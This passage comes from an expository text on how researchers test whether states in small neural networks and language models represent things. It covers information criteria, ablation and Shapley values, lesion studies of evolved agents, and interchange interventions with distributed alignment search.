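The bell-shaped value units described earlier are a counterexample. Suppose such a unit's activation peaks at 1 at a medium concentration and falls to 0.456 at one lower and one higher concentration. Its activation carries information about how far the concentration is from medium, but it does not preserve the order of concentrations or map them one-to-one. Mandik and colleagues could respond by mapping 0.456 to the pair of concentrations, since they allow the states of the network and the environment to be divided into regions. However,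 if we can choose the regions freely, nearly any state that carries information will satisfy some one-to-one mapping. They acknowledge that even shirt numbers in a sports team are isomorphic to the players, in the minimal sense that each number belongs to one player. Requiring isomorphism therefore adds little to requiring that a state carry information.

Their account also makes error hard to explain. They identify a representation's content with the thing it represents, and suggest that an apparent representation of something that doesn't exist has no content. That makes it hard to say what is wrong with a memory signal that matches no concentration the worm has ever encountered.

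### The criteria and how to test them

Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "representation" for states that meet different requirements. In *Misrepresentations*, a later paper, Harvey suggests that such disputes waste time because people don't recognise how many incompatible senses the word has. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), the philosopher Rosa Cao was willing to let neuroscientists keep using the word for states that have little to do with mental representations. She objected only to switching between the two senses and pretending to have an explanation. The table lists the most common requirements.

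| Criterion | What could establish it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The state carries information about X | A probe or a calculation of mutual information, with X varied independently of similar properties | Whether anything uses the state |
| The system uses that information | Altering the state while the input stays the same, and getting the change in behaviour that the information predicts | Which of several closely related properties the state is about |
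| The state can be wrong about X | A case where the state occurs without X and the agent acts as if X were there, with an independent standard of success | Whether the standard applies to the state or only to the behaviour |
| The state stands in for X when X is absent | Hiding X, checking that the agent still takes it into account, then exchanging the state for one that a different X left behind | Whether states about things still in view are representations |

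Baker and colleagues distinguish two further aspects between carrying information and being used. Information is useful if it bears on the agent's goals. A rat looking for food in a maze has no use for information about the texture of the walls until it needs to climb out. Information is in a usable format if later parts of the system could feasibly extract it. Signals from the retina contain information about what an object is, but the brain has to process them further before a linear probe could read that information. A successful linear probe therefore shows more than the presence of information, although the system may still ignore it.

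They arrange existing ideas of representation into three levels: states that carry information, states that are usable, and states that the system actually uses. They do not consider the later levels more correct, because different research projects need different concepts. An engineer comparing the hidden layers of two networks may need only the first level. The first level is too permissive for explaining behaviour, since by that standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. It also does not settle what a state represents. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, all at once.

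In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed that a component of a language model represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the component can misrepresent the property. The proposal combines the first three rows of the table. It does not require the property to be absent, which suits language models because researchers often want to know how a model represents words that are still in its input.

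Marstaller and colleagues, who proposed R, put more weight on whether a state can stand in for something the agent isn't currently sensing, because they regard representations as internal models that can guide an agent even without sensory information. Mirolli also searched evolved agents for such states.

A unit can meet some of the criteria without meeting all of them. Unit B in the hand-built robot meets only the first. Unit A also meets the second, but it cannot stand in for an absent light, and whether it can misrepresent the lamp depends on what it represents. A unit with a strong connection to itself, which stays on after a brief input ends, could stand in for that input if it were connected to the steering. The worm's feedback signals might meet all four criteria, but the published experiment shows only that the worm needs the connections that carry them.

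### What the word adds

Even if a state meets every criterion, calling it a representation might not help to explain anything. Tonneau recounts that in 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the Watt governor as an example of a machine without representations, and suggested that cognition resembles such a machine more than a digital computer. The governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins two weighted arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine.

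The angle of the governor's arms carries information about the engine's speed and controls the valve. It can arguably be wrong if a joint sticks. But two linked equations, one for the angle and one for the speed, are enough to predict what the machine does. Anthony Chemero, a philosopher who defends such explanations, asks what talk of representation adds once we have a complete dynamical account.

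One reply to Chemero is that thinking in terms of representations helps researchers find the causal account. Mandik and colleagues imagined a person in thick fog trying to work out whether it was getting thinner. The person would have to remember how thick the fog had been, so Mandik and colleagues predicted that a worm with one sensor would also need a memory, and they looked for it in the feedback connections. Cliff and Noble accept that representation is useful at this stage but expect it to become unnecessary once the causal analysis is complete, so this reply does not answer Chemero.

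A better reply is that representation can describe what different networks have in common. Two worms may have quite different weights, and therefore different equations, yet both may steer by comparing the present concentration with a remembered one. This shared description predicts that both will turn if an experimenter replaces the remembered value with a higher one. As a defender of Chemero could point out, each worm's equations already imply this result, and dynamical theory has its own ways of describing similarities between systems. But someone who had only the equations would still have to notice that some variable in each worm depends on the past concentration and affects turning accordingly, which amounts to discovering what Mandik and colleagues call a memory representation.

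So a representational claim probably adds no predictions to a complete account, but complete accounts are rare even for small networks. Fitzpatrick had the full equations for the agent he evolved, which had the same architecture as Beer's, but still could not trace in detail how one hidden unit came to respond differently to the two shapes. Researchers can use the claim that a state in such a network carries particular information, and that the network uses it, to predict an experiment's result before anyone has worked out the full dynamics. Chemero's objection still applies to claims that yield no such prediction.

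## Ablation: removing a part and measuring the behaviour

If a robot steers by a unit's activity, it should steer worse without that unit. Ablation tests this prediction by removing the unit and observing what the robot does. Researchers have studied brains this way for over two hundred years. In a simulated network, they can also put the unit back afterwards and run the same trial with a different unit missing.

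### Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

The experimenter first chooses a part to remove, which can be a sensor, a hidden unit, a group of units or a single connection. The units that received its activation still add up their inputs, so the experimenter also chooses a value to replace that activation. The altered network then runs the same trials with its other weights unchanged. The experimenter compares its behaviour with that of the intact network and of copies missing other parts.

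The simplest replacement is zero, which removes everything the unit was sending, including any constant push on the units that receive it. Replacing the activation with its average over many trials keeps the push and removes only the variation. A third option, resampling, uses the unit's activation from a randomly chosen trial. The unit then has a value that it normally takes, but one unrelated to what is currently at the sensors. These replacements have different effects on the hand-built robot:

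| Unit | Replacement | Output, light on left | Output, light on right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Zero | 0.119 (turns right) | 0.119 (turns right) |
| A | Its average, 0.5 | 0.5 (drives straight) | 0.5 (drives straight) |
| A | Value from a random trial | 0.821 or 0.179 | 0.821 or 0.179 |
| C | Zero | 0.971 (turns left) | 0.617 (turns left) |
| C | Its average, 0.5 | 0.821 (turns left) | 0.179 (turns right) |
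| C | Value from a random trial | 0.821 (turns left) | 0.179 (turns right) |

Fixing A or C at its average value reveals a difference between them that zeroing does not. The robot can't steer with A fixed at its average, but it steers normally with C fixed at its average, because C never varies. Its steering therefore depends on the variation in A and on the constant level of C.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three replacements on one scale. They pair each trial with a partner that differs only in the property of interest, such as the side of the light. If the unit's activation is a on this trial and a′ on its partner, replacing it with a value v amounts to a dose of

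$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 puts it midway between the two activations, and −1 gives it the partner's activation. When the light is on the left, a is 0.881 and a′ is 0.119 for unit A, so zeroing A is a dose of 2 × 0.5/(−0.762) = −1.31. When the light is on the right, it is a dose of 1.31. Zeroing A therefore replaces the normal signal with a slightly exaggerated version of its opposite in the first case, and slightly exaggerates the normal signal in the second. Both times the robot gets the signal for a light on the right, rather than no signal, so it turns right.

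### When removing one unit costs nothing

Suppose a different network has three hidden units, D, E and F, and scores 1 if its agent reaches a target and 0 if it doesn't. D tracks the target perfectly but has no outgoing connection. E and F both connect to the motors, and either is enough for the agent to reach the target. Removing any one of the three units leaves the score at 1, but removing E and F together reduces it to 0. An experimenter who tried only single ablations would wrongly conclude that no hidden unit matters.

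The Shapley value takes such combinations into account. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of people has earned together. For a network, the experimenter starts with every part removed and restores the parts one at a time in some order, crediting each with the change in score when it returns. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

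$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\big]$$

Here n is the number of parts, R is one of the n! orders, Sᵢ(R) is the set of parts that come before part i in that order, and v is the score of a network that has only the parts listed. With three units there are six orders. For each order, the table shows which unit raises the score from 0 to 1 when it is restored, first for the network just described and then for one that needs both E and F.

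| Order of return | Either E or F is enough | Both E and F are needed |
|---|---|---|
| D, E, F | E | F |
| D, F, E | F | E |
| E, D, F | E | F |
| E, F, D | E | F |
| F, D, E | F | E |
| F, E, D | F | E |

In both networks, E and F are each credited with the behaviour in three of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. D's value is 0, even though a probe could read the target from it without error. The two networks have the same Shapley values, but single ablations distinguish them, because removing either E or F alone leaves the behaviour intact in the first network and eliminates it in the second.

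Fakhar and Hilgetag also calculated interactions between parts in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022). The interaction of two parts is their contribution when treated as a single part, minus the sum of what each contributes when the other is missing. A negative result means the parts overlap, and a positive one means they achieve more together than separately.

*Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues, 2024) simulated both arrangements for pairs of brain regions. It also simulated a third, in which the two regions inhibit each other and performance is normal if both are intact or both are missing. A robot would behave this way if two units pushed it equally hard in opposite directions. Removing one would make it drive in circles, and removing both would make it drive straight again.

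| How E and F work | Cost of removing either one | Cost of removing both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| They cancel out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Shapley values add up to the intact network's score minus the score with everything removed. In the last row that difference is 0, and both units have a Shapley value of 0 even though removing either one alone ruins the behaviour.

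Zavaglia and colleagues used records of real brain damage from 581 stroke patients, but invented the function that the damage impaired, so they knew which regions mattered. Methods that considered one region at a time gave substantial credit to several regions even when only one mattered. Two methods that considered many regions together, one of them based on Shapley values, were more accurate. Inferring a region's role from patients is difficult partly because a stroke often damages several regions at once. Experimenters who choose their own ablations avoid that problem, but still have to account for interactions between parts.

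The number of orders grows so quickly with the number of units that most networks have too many to try. With 19 units there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orders and 524,288 combinations of present and missing units. Researchers therefore average over a random sample of orders. In the example, E's credit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so an average over 1,000 random orders typically differs from the true value of 1/2 by about 0.016.

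Fakhar and Hilgetag credit the method to Keinan, Ruppin and colleagues, who proposed it in 2004 for attributing functions in artificial and biological networks. Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025) applied it on a much larger scale in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, using about seven billion combinations of simulated lesions in models of the human brain.

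### Lesioning a network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single ablations with Shapley values in a network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. A second network compressed each frame to six numbers. The playing network received the numbers for two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a shot is moving. It had 51 connections and 19 units, including 12 inputs and six outputs, one for each possible action. An evolutionary algorithm had set both its wiring and its weights.

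The network played poorly, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Fakhar and Hilgetag had chosen it from 32 candidates because it reached 1,300 during evolution, so its selection was probably partly luck. But it averaged only 175 when they fed it noise and 129 when they shuffled its weights, which shows that it had some skill that ablation could remove.

They removed each unit and each connection in turn, playing 8,192 games for each ablation. Removing either of two input units hurt performance badly, removing most of the others made little difference, and removing either of two other units improved the score. The most damaging connection to remove ran from an output unit back to itself, but removing that whole unit, with all 11 of its connections, did no harm.

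Recordings of the network's activity explained the paradox. The unit was the output for doing nothing. One input unit excited it strongly, but a negative connection from the output unit to itself kept its activation low. Without that self-connection, its activation rose above that of the other outputs and the player froze. When Fakhar and Hilgetag also cut the connection from the input unit, the player recovered. Neuroscientists call recovery after a second lesion the Sprague effect, after experiments on cats in the 1960s. Evolution had added a second connection to cancel the harmful input, which an engineer would have left out.

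A simplified version shows what the Shapley values add. Suppose the score is 0 when the input is connected and the self-connection is missing, and 1 otherwise. Both connections start out removed. Restoring the input first lowers the score from 1 to 0, and restoring the self-connection then raises it back to 1. If the self-connection is restored first, neither step changes the score. Averaged over the two orders, the credit is 1/2 for the self-connection and −1/2 for the input. Fakhar and Hilgetag's estimates for the real connections, based on samples of 1,000 orders, have the same signs. Cutting the input alone changed nothing, so single ablations had revealed only the self-connection.

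The Shapley values also ranked the do-nothing unit as the most important in the network. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single ablations give biased results, but the two methods seem to measure different things. When parts are restored in a random order, on average half of the others are still missing as a given part returns, so its Shapley value largely describes what it does in badly damaged copies of the network. The single ablation correctly shows that the intact network doesn't need its do-nothing unit.

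### Looking at how behaviour changes

Comparing an agent's paths before and after ablation can show how its behaviour got worse, which a score can't. Bongard made this comparison in *Evolved Sensor Fusion and Dissociation in an Embodied Agent*, using simulated four-legged agents that had evolved to walk to the source of a chemical. The agents had touch sensors in their feet, angle sensors in four joints, and a chemical sensor at the tip of each of their two antennae. These sensors fed six interconnected hidden units, which controlled eight motors. Each of the ten evolutionary runs produced an agent that walked towards the source when it was placed in each of four positions.

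In the run he studied most closely, Bongard zeroed both chemical sensors of the best agent, and it still walked forwards but no longer headed for the source. When he zeroed the touch sensors, it could no longer walk properly. If he had recorded only the final distance from the source, the touch sensors might have seemed to be part of the agent's sense of smell.

Bongard then zeroed each hidden unit in turn. With either the first or the fourth unit zeroed, the agent took much the same paths as it did without its chemical sensors. He suggests that these two units adjust the direction of travel, while the other four presumably produce the walking movements. This division of labour seems to have evolved gradually. The final agent came from generation 50. In the best agent from generation 15, no hidden unit had this effect when zeroed, and in generation 25 the fourth unit had it weakly.

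The comparison is promising because it links a hidden unit to particular sensors by how the agent behaves when either is removed. But Bongard judged the similarity of the paths by eye, and he ablated hidden units in only one run. The results for the angle sensors suggest that ablating hidden units in another run could have given different results. Without these sensors, the final agent in the main run walked less far, while the best agents of two other runs walked just as far but in a different direction, although all three had the same body, sensors and task.

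Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, looked for parts that do the same job in different networks. Their robot had to guide a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. They trained five networks from scratch by reinforcement learning and divided the second-to-last layer of each into ten groups of neighbouring units. They then zeroed one group at a time and recorded the sideways movement and rotation that the network output for each of 24 images of the wire. This gave 48 numbers for each of the 50 ablations. A clustering algorithm sorted the ablations into six clusters, each of which included groups from at least four of the five networks. Lillian and colleagues conclude that the networks, like the human brain, have clearly localised functions.

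The evidence for this is weak. Removing a group shifted the network's output in the same direction whatever the image showed, as expected if the group had been adding a constant amount. Zeroing C had the same effect on the hand-built robot. The groups may also have carried information about the wire, but replacing their activations with averages would have been a better test of that.

The constant shifts also make the clusters less surprising. If a shift is nearly the same for all 24 images, two numbers describe it almost completely, one for sideways movement and one for rotation. Shifts from unrelated networks could easily fall close together on such a simple map. Lillian and colleagues didn't compare their results with results from untrained networks or random groups of units. They also measured only responses to stored images and didn't test whether the robot could still follow a wire.

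No single ablation stopped either movement entirely, and the paper compares this to the brain's resilience to damage. But the networks were trained with 20 per cent dropout, so they had already learned to work with parts missing.

### Whether striking activity predicts importance

Researchers often single out units that respond to one kind of thing, and it would be convenient if these units were also the ones that mattered most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in networks that recognise images. They measured how selective each unit was with the index

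$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most and μ_−max is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. Morcos and colleagues then zeroed each unit and measured how much the network's error increased.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage done by removing it (rank correlation 0.095). In networks trained on small photographs, removing the more selective units tended to do less damage (−0.428). These networks were much larger than an evolved controller, so many units may have duplicated each other's work, as E and F did.

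Later studies suggest that such overlap explains part of the result. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the finding for single units, but that selectivity appeared to help the network when they removed many units together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes the benefit as mild. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a selective unit reduced accuracy for particular classes, though not always the class that the unit responded to most. Accuracy for other classes often rose, offsetting the loss, so the damage could be hidden in overall performance.

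Leavitt and Morcos also point out that ablation removes a unit from a network trained with that unit present, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a unit. They therefore changed the training to penalise selectivity. In one type of network, this reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy. Selective units are evidently not necessary for recognising images well. However, a network trained under the penalty is a different network, so an ordinary one may still rely on its selective units.

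A unit's activity is also an unreliable guide to how much it contributes. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, trained a recurrent network of 36 hidden units to continue a chaotic series of numbers. They calculated Shapley values from the output itself instead of a score, so each unit had a value at every moment. One unit made a large contribution to the output even though its activation stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007. Some units with very similar activity made quite different contributions.

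This happens partly because a large outgoing weight can amplify a small activation, and partly because a unit's contribution depends on the other units' activations. Suppose an output unit adds two inputs and applies tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. If both inputs are 1, the output is 0.964 and each input has a Shapley value of 0.482. If the first input stays at 1 but the second is −1, the output is 0, and the first input's Shapley value rises to 0.762, because without it the output would be −0.762.

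The mismatch in the 36-unit network may have another cause. After training, the network took its own output as input, so removing a unit changed everything that followed. In a chaotic series, small changes grow with time. A unit could therefore have a large Shapley value because removing it makes the series diverge from its original course, even if the unit supplies little of the signal.

### Checking that an effect means what it seems to

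Ablation results can mislead for reasons other than overlap between units. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined several of these in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another). The same checks would work on a small controller.

One check is whether the experiment removed the intended part. Huang found existing code that was supposed to zero a single head but instead zeroed a slice of the output after the model had mixed the contributions of all the heads in that layer. The effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Huang's corrected code includes tests that only the intended numbers change and that undoing the ablation restores the original output exactly.

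The score must also be able to change when a part is removed. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could make its score worse. On a copying task, where it had to complete a repeated list of four words, it was right 99.5 per cent of the time. An ablation could greatly reduce the probability the model gave to the correct answer without changing its output, so Huang measured the logarithm of that probability. For a steering robot, the equivalent is to record how sharply it turns as well as which way.

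A few of the 144 heads will look important by chance. Huang picked the top five using half of the copying examples and measured their effect on the other half. Removing one of these heads reduced the log-probability by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an average effect as the chosen five.

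Removing the five heads might damage the model in general, so this result doesn't show whether they have a particular role in copying. Huang compared the effect on copying with the effect on addition. Removing the five heads affected copying more, but nearly 8 per cent of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large, and in a larger repeat of the experiment this rose to 27 per cent. So there is good evidence that copying depends on these heads, but not that they are specialised for it.

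Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which losing one part impairs task X but not Y and losing another impairs Y but not X. Bongard's agents showed half of this pattern, since they could walk without heading for the source but couldn't reach the source without walking. As Fakhar and Hilgetag point out, even a full double dissociation relies on removing one part at a time, so interactions between parts can still make the result misleading.

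#### Abnormal states

Huang acknowledges that some of the damage from zeroing a head could come from putting the model in an abnormal state. Setting a unit to its average instead does not always solve this problem. If a unit is always close to 0 or 1, for example, an average of 0.5 is a value it never has. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more harm than fixing them at zero. The units in their networks output zero whenever their summed input is negative, so zero may well have been the more normal value.

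A resampled activation is normal for the unit, but it may never occur alongside the other units' current activations. No replacement is entirely neutral, so a conclusion that holds when the unit is set to zero, but not when it is set to its average or a resampled value, probably reflects the replacement as much as the unit.

#### Apparent compensation

When researchers remove part of a language model, other parts often seem to compensate for some of the loss. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these parts were already counteracting the one removed. For example, suppose unit M has an activation of 1, which it adds to an output, while unit N receives M's activation and subtracts half of it from the same output. The output is 0.5. Without M, N has nothing to subtract, so the output falls to 0, a drop of 0.5 rather than 1. N seems to have made up half of the loss, even though the rule it follows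 hasn't changed.

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether later components switch on only when a few important units are disrupted beyond some threshold. In four language models that were judging statements true or false, they changed the activation of those units by different amounts and measured the effects of 81 later components on the answer. If a component had such a threshold, its effect should stay constant below it. For 68 of the 81, the effect instead followed a straight line as the activation changed, and the lines gave good predictions for amounts that the researchers had not used in fitting them. Of these 68 components, 52 opposed the signal from the important units and 16 reinforced it.

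This is good evidence against an emergency mechanism in these models, although it comes mainly from one task. The researchers also chose components whose weights favoured words for truth or falsity, so opposition may be more or less common elsewhere. Their method could help with small networks, where an experimenter could weaken a unit in steps and see whether the others respond gradually or suddenly.

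An agent's actions affect its later sensor readings, and this feedback can also hide the damage from an ablation. If an ablation makes a robot turn too gently towards a light, the light stays off to one side, so the sensor readings remain unequal and the robot keeps turning. It may reach the light only slightly late. Feeding the damaged network the sensor readings recorded from an intact run removes this correction and shows how much the network's output has changed.

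### A part that matters may not represent what it seems to

In 2017, Jonas and Kording tried ablation on a simulated microprocessor, a machine that engineers fully understand. They disabled each transistor in turn and recorded which video games would still start, as Fakhar and Hilgetag recount. Some transistors were necessary for some games but not for others. Jonas and Kording judged such results "grossly misleading" as evidence that a transistor is dedicated to particular games, because each transistor performs a simple function that isn't specific to any game.

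The ablations correctly showed that those games didn't start without those transistors. It would have been a mistake to infer a transistor's function from what failed without it. The same mistake is possible with Bongard's fourth hidden unit. The agent needs this unit to head for the source, but the unit might carry the difference between the two chemical readings, a command to turn, or a constant level that the steering depends on. Zeroing it could produce the same path in all three cases.

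Replacing the unit's activation with its average would test the third possibility. To separate the first two, Bongard would have needed trials in which the chemical readings and the turning did not vary together. A more specific label, such as a place in a room for a unit that looks like a place cell, has even more alternative explanations that predict the same loss of performance.

Ablation can therefore show that a unit's activity affects behaviour, but not that the effect depends on the information a researcher has attributed to the unit. If the fourth unit carries the source's location to the motors, then giving it the activation it had when the source was on the other side should make the agent walk to the wrong place, not just perform worse.

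## Replacing or stimulating a state instead of removing it

If one value of a network's internal state means X and another means Y, changing the first to the second should make the network behave as if Y were true. We can therefore predict which behaviour should follow, whereas with ablation we can usually predict only a loss of performance.

### Stimulating a forager in an empty arena

Thomas Hope, Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi tested directional predictions on simulated foragers that had evolved to choose the larger of two amounts of food. Hope (2008) describes the foragers' world in *On the Structure of Semantic Number Knowledge* as a grid of 100 × 100 squares, each holding up to nine berries. A forager sensed its own square and the three squares ahead of it, with nine sensory units for each square. Five berries in a square switched on five of its nine units at random, so no single unit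 stood for a particular number. The forager could turn, move forward or eat, and its fitness was the amount of food it collected per time step of its life.

Hope tested which agents compared quantities by putting each one in an arena of 3 × 3 squares, with food only in the two far corners, and recording which corner it chose. Many agents did no better than chance, and some always went right. These agents could still collect plenty of food because they chose quickly. Hope analysed the most accurate agent, which had 25 hidden units. It made more errors when the amounts were large and fewer when the amounts differed widely, as people do when they compare numbers.

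In their first study of such foragers, the three researchers looked for single units whose average activation stood for a quantity. One unit, whose average activation fell as the quantity rose, passed what they called a "representation test".

Hope later extended the search to combinations of units. He left the arena empty and held some units at their average activations from when there were, for example, seven berries on the left and three on the right. If those activations represented the food, the agent should go left. He could treat each unit as representing the left amount, the right amount, their relative difference or their absolute difference, or leave it alone. Five options for each of 25 units give about 3 × 10¹⁷ assignments, so he used an evolutionary algorithm to find one that reproduced the agent's ordinary choices well.

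With the best assignment, the agent's scores in the empty arena accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in its ordinary scores across 72 combinations of amounts. The amounts themselves, with their mean and difference, accounted for 74 per cent, so Hope estimates that the assignment captured about 80 per cent of their influence. In almost all the units involved, average activation rose or fell steadily with the quantity. Hope, Stoianov and Zorzi (2010) later presented the method in *Through Neural Stimulation to Behavior Manipulation*, again reporting units whose activity only rises or only falls as the numbers being compared increase. They likened the method to stimulating nerve cells in a living brain.

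This is much better evidence than a tuning curve. The agent had no food to sense, so its choices must have depended on the activations Hope imposed. But the 59 per cent is probably an overestimate, because the search ran for about four million steps and Hope measured the fit on the same 72 combinations used to guide the search. Hope could have tested the assignment more fairly by choosing it using some of the combinations and predicting the agent's choices for the rest.

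Hope had first tried the method on an agent that caught circles and avoided squares, a variant of Beer's task. For each of its seven hidden units, he calculated one average activation over the circle trials and another over the square trials. He then repeated the trials with some units held at their average for the wrong shape. There were only 128 combinations of units, so he tried them all. When he held one set of six units this way, the agent caught every square and avoided every circle. An agent that guessed would have been wrong about half the time.

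One of the six units may not have carried information about shape. Its average was nearly the same for both shapes, and holding only the other five still reversed 96 per cent of the choices. Hope suggests that holding the sixth helped only by stopping it from varying.

Beer had concluded that the activity in his agent did not code particular features of the falling objects. Hope presents the reversal as a rebuttal, but it is not decisive, because the agent always had to catch circles and avoid squares. The imposed activations could therefore have represented "approach" and "avoid" instead of "circle" and "square". The averages also covered whole trials, including the end, when the agent was already close to a circle or far from a square. A task in which the agent sometimes had to catch squares would separate shape from action.

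### Swapping in a state from another input

An interchange intervention replaces a state with one recorded from a single run on another input, instead of with an average. The researcher first runs the network on a source input and records the state. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, replaces the corresponding state with the recorded one, and lets the rest of the network continue.

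Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it first stores a + b in one state, then adds c. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives 6, and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives 15. If the researcher is right, the state holds 9 in the source run, and copying it into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12, which differs from both original answers.

An output of 12 fits the interpretation, but it also fits two others, as the first column of predictions shows:

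| What the state holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 16 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |

Each number in the first source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6. The second source gives a different output for every row. The researcher has to choose inputs for which the rival interpretations make different predictions, as with the labels for unit A in the hand-built robot.

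Duplication can make this test misleading, as it can with ablation. If the network kept two copies of a + b and used their average, replacing one copy with its value from the first source would give (3 + 9)/2 + 3 = 9, and the state would seem to hold only a.

Researchers usually test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted output:

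$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\,[\,y_i=\hat y_i\,]$$

Here N is the number of swaps, yᵢ is the network's output after swap i, and ŷᵢ is the output that the interpretation predicts. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

How high a score must be to count as good depends on the pairs of runs. If the light is on a random side in each run, it is on the same side in the base and source half the time, and for those pairs the interpretation predicts that the swap will change nothing. Swapping the robot's idle unit B never changes the steering, so B would score 50 per cent as a supposed controller of steering. If the researcher uses only pairs with the light on different sides, B scores 0 and A scores 100 per cent.

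Geiger and colleagues generalised this kind of test into a framework called causal abstraction. The researcher writes the interpretation as a small program and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The program is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable affects the program's answer in the same way that the corresponding swap affects the network's. Two programs that always give the same answers can respond differently to such changes. For example, a + (b + c) always equals (a + b) + c. But if a = 1 and c = 3, and the sum in brackets is replaced with its value for the input (4, 9, 5), the first program gives 1 + 14 = 15 and the second gives 13 + 3 = 16.

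### Directions spread over several units

The part of the network that matches a variable need not be a single unit. Suppose the adding network has two hidden units that mix s = a + b with c:

$$h_1 = 0.6s + 0.8c, \qquad h_2 = 0.8s - 0.6c$$

Its output is 1.4h₁ + 0.2h₂, which always equals s + c. The table shows what happens to the base run (1, 2, 3) when different values are taken from the source run (4, 5, 6).

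| What comes from the source | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Unit 1 | 10.2 | 0.6 | 14.4 |
| Unit 2 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Both units | 10.2 | 3.6 | 15 |
| Only s | 7.8 | 5.4 | 12 |

Swapping whole units never gives 12. But s always equals 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂, so it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Changing the state only along that direction gives the predicted answer and leaves c unchanged.

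For a larger network, the general form of the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

The matrix Q rotates the activations onto new axes. D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each axis to be swapped and a 0 for every other axis, and I is the identity matrix. Q⁻¹ rotates the result back.

In practice, nobody knows Q beforehand. Distributed alignment search, another method from Geiger and colleagues, finds it by gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts Q until the swaps produce the outputs that the program predicts. Because the search optimizes the score directly, only pairs that it didn't use give a fair test. Even then, a mapping more flexible than a rotation may fit several different programs.

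### Number variables in recurrent networks

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) used this search on networks that had learned to match a quantity. Each network read between 1 and 20 item symbols and then a trigger symbol, and had to produce one response symbol for each item, followed by an end symbol. The networks learned by predicting the next symbol, and no symbol stood for a number. The researchers left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to check that the networks generalised.

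They trained LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a related type of network that uses learned gates to control how much of the old state to keep. Most had a hidden state of 128 numbers. Each training condition had five networks, all more than 99 per cent accurate at the task before the analysis began.

Two simple programs could produce this behaviour. An up-down program keeps one count, adding one for each item and subtracting one for each response, and stops when the count returns to zero. An up-up program counts the items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. Both also track whether the trigger has appeared.

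Suppose the source run has read three items. The base run has read one item and the trigger and given one response, so it is about to stop. If the network keeps a single up-down count, copying that count from the source run should change the base run's count from 0 to 3, and the network should give three more responses. If the network instead keeps separate counts of items and responses, copying only the item count should leave it with three items and one response, so it should give only two more.

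Grant and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of runs to find each set of directions, then tested that set on separate pairs. A swap counted as correct only if the network then produced exactly the right number of responses and the end symbol. The items and responses had different symbols in one version of the task and shared a symbol in another. The table gives the percentage of correct swaps.

| Network and mapping | Up-down count, different symbols | Item count, different symbols | Up-down count, shared symbol | Item count, shared symbol |
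|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, rotation | 94.6 | 48.1 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| LSTM, rotation | 99.3 | 54.2 | 95.8 | 86.0 |
| GRU, linear | 99.1 | 91.7 | 99.1 | 97.4 |
| LSTM, linear | 99.3 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

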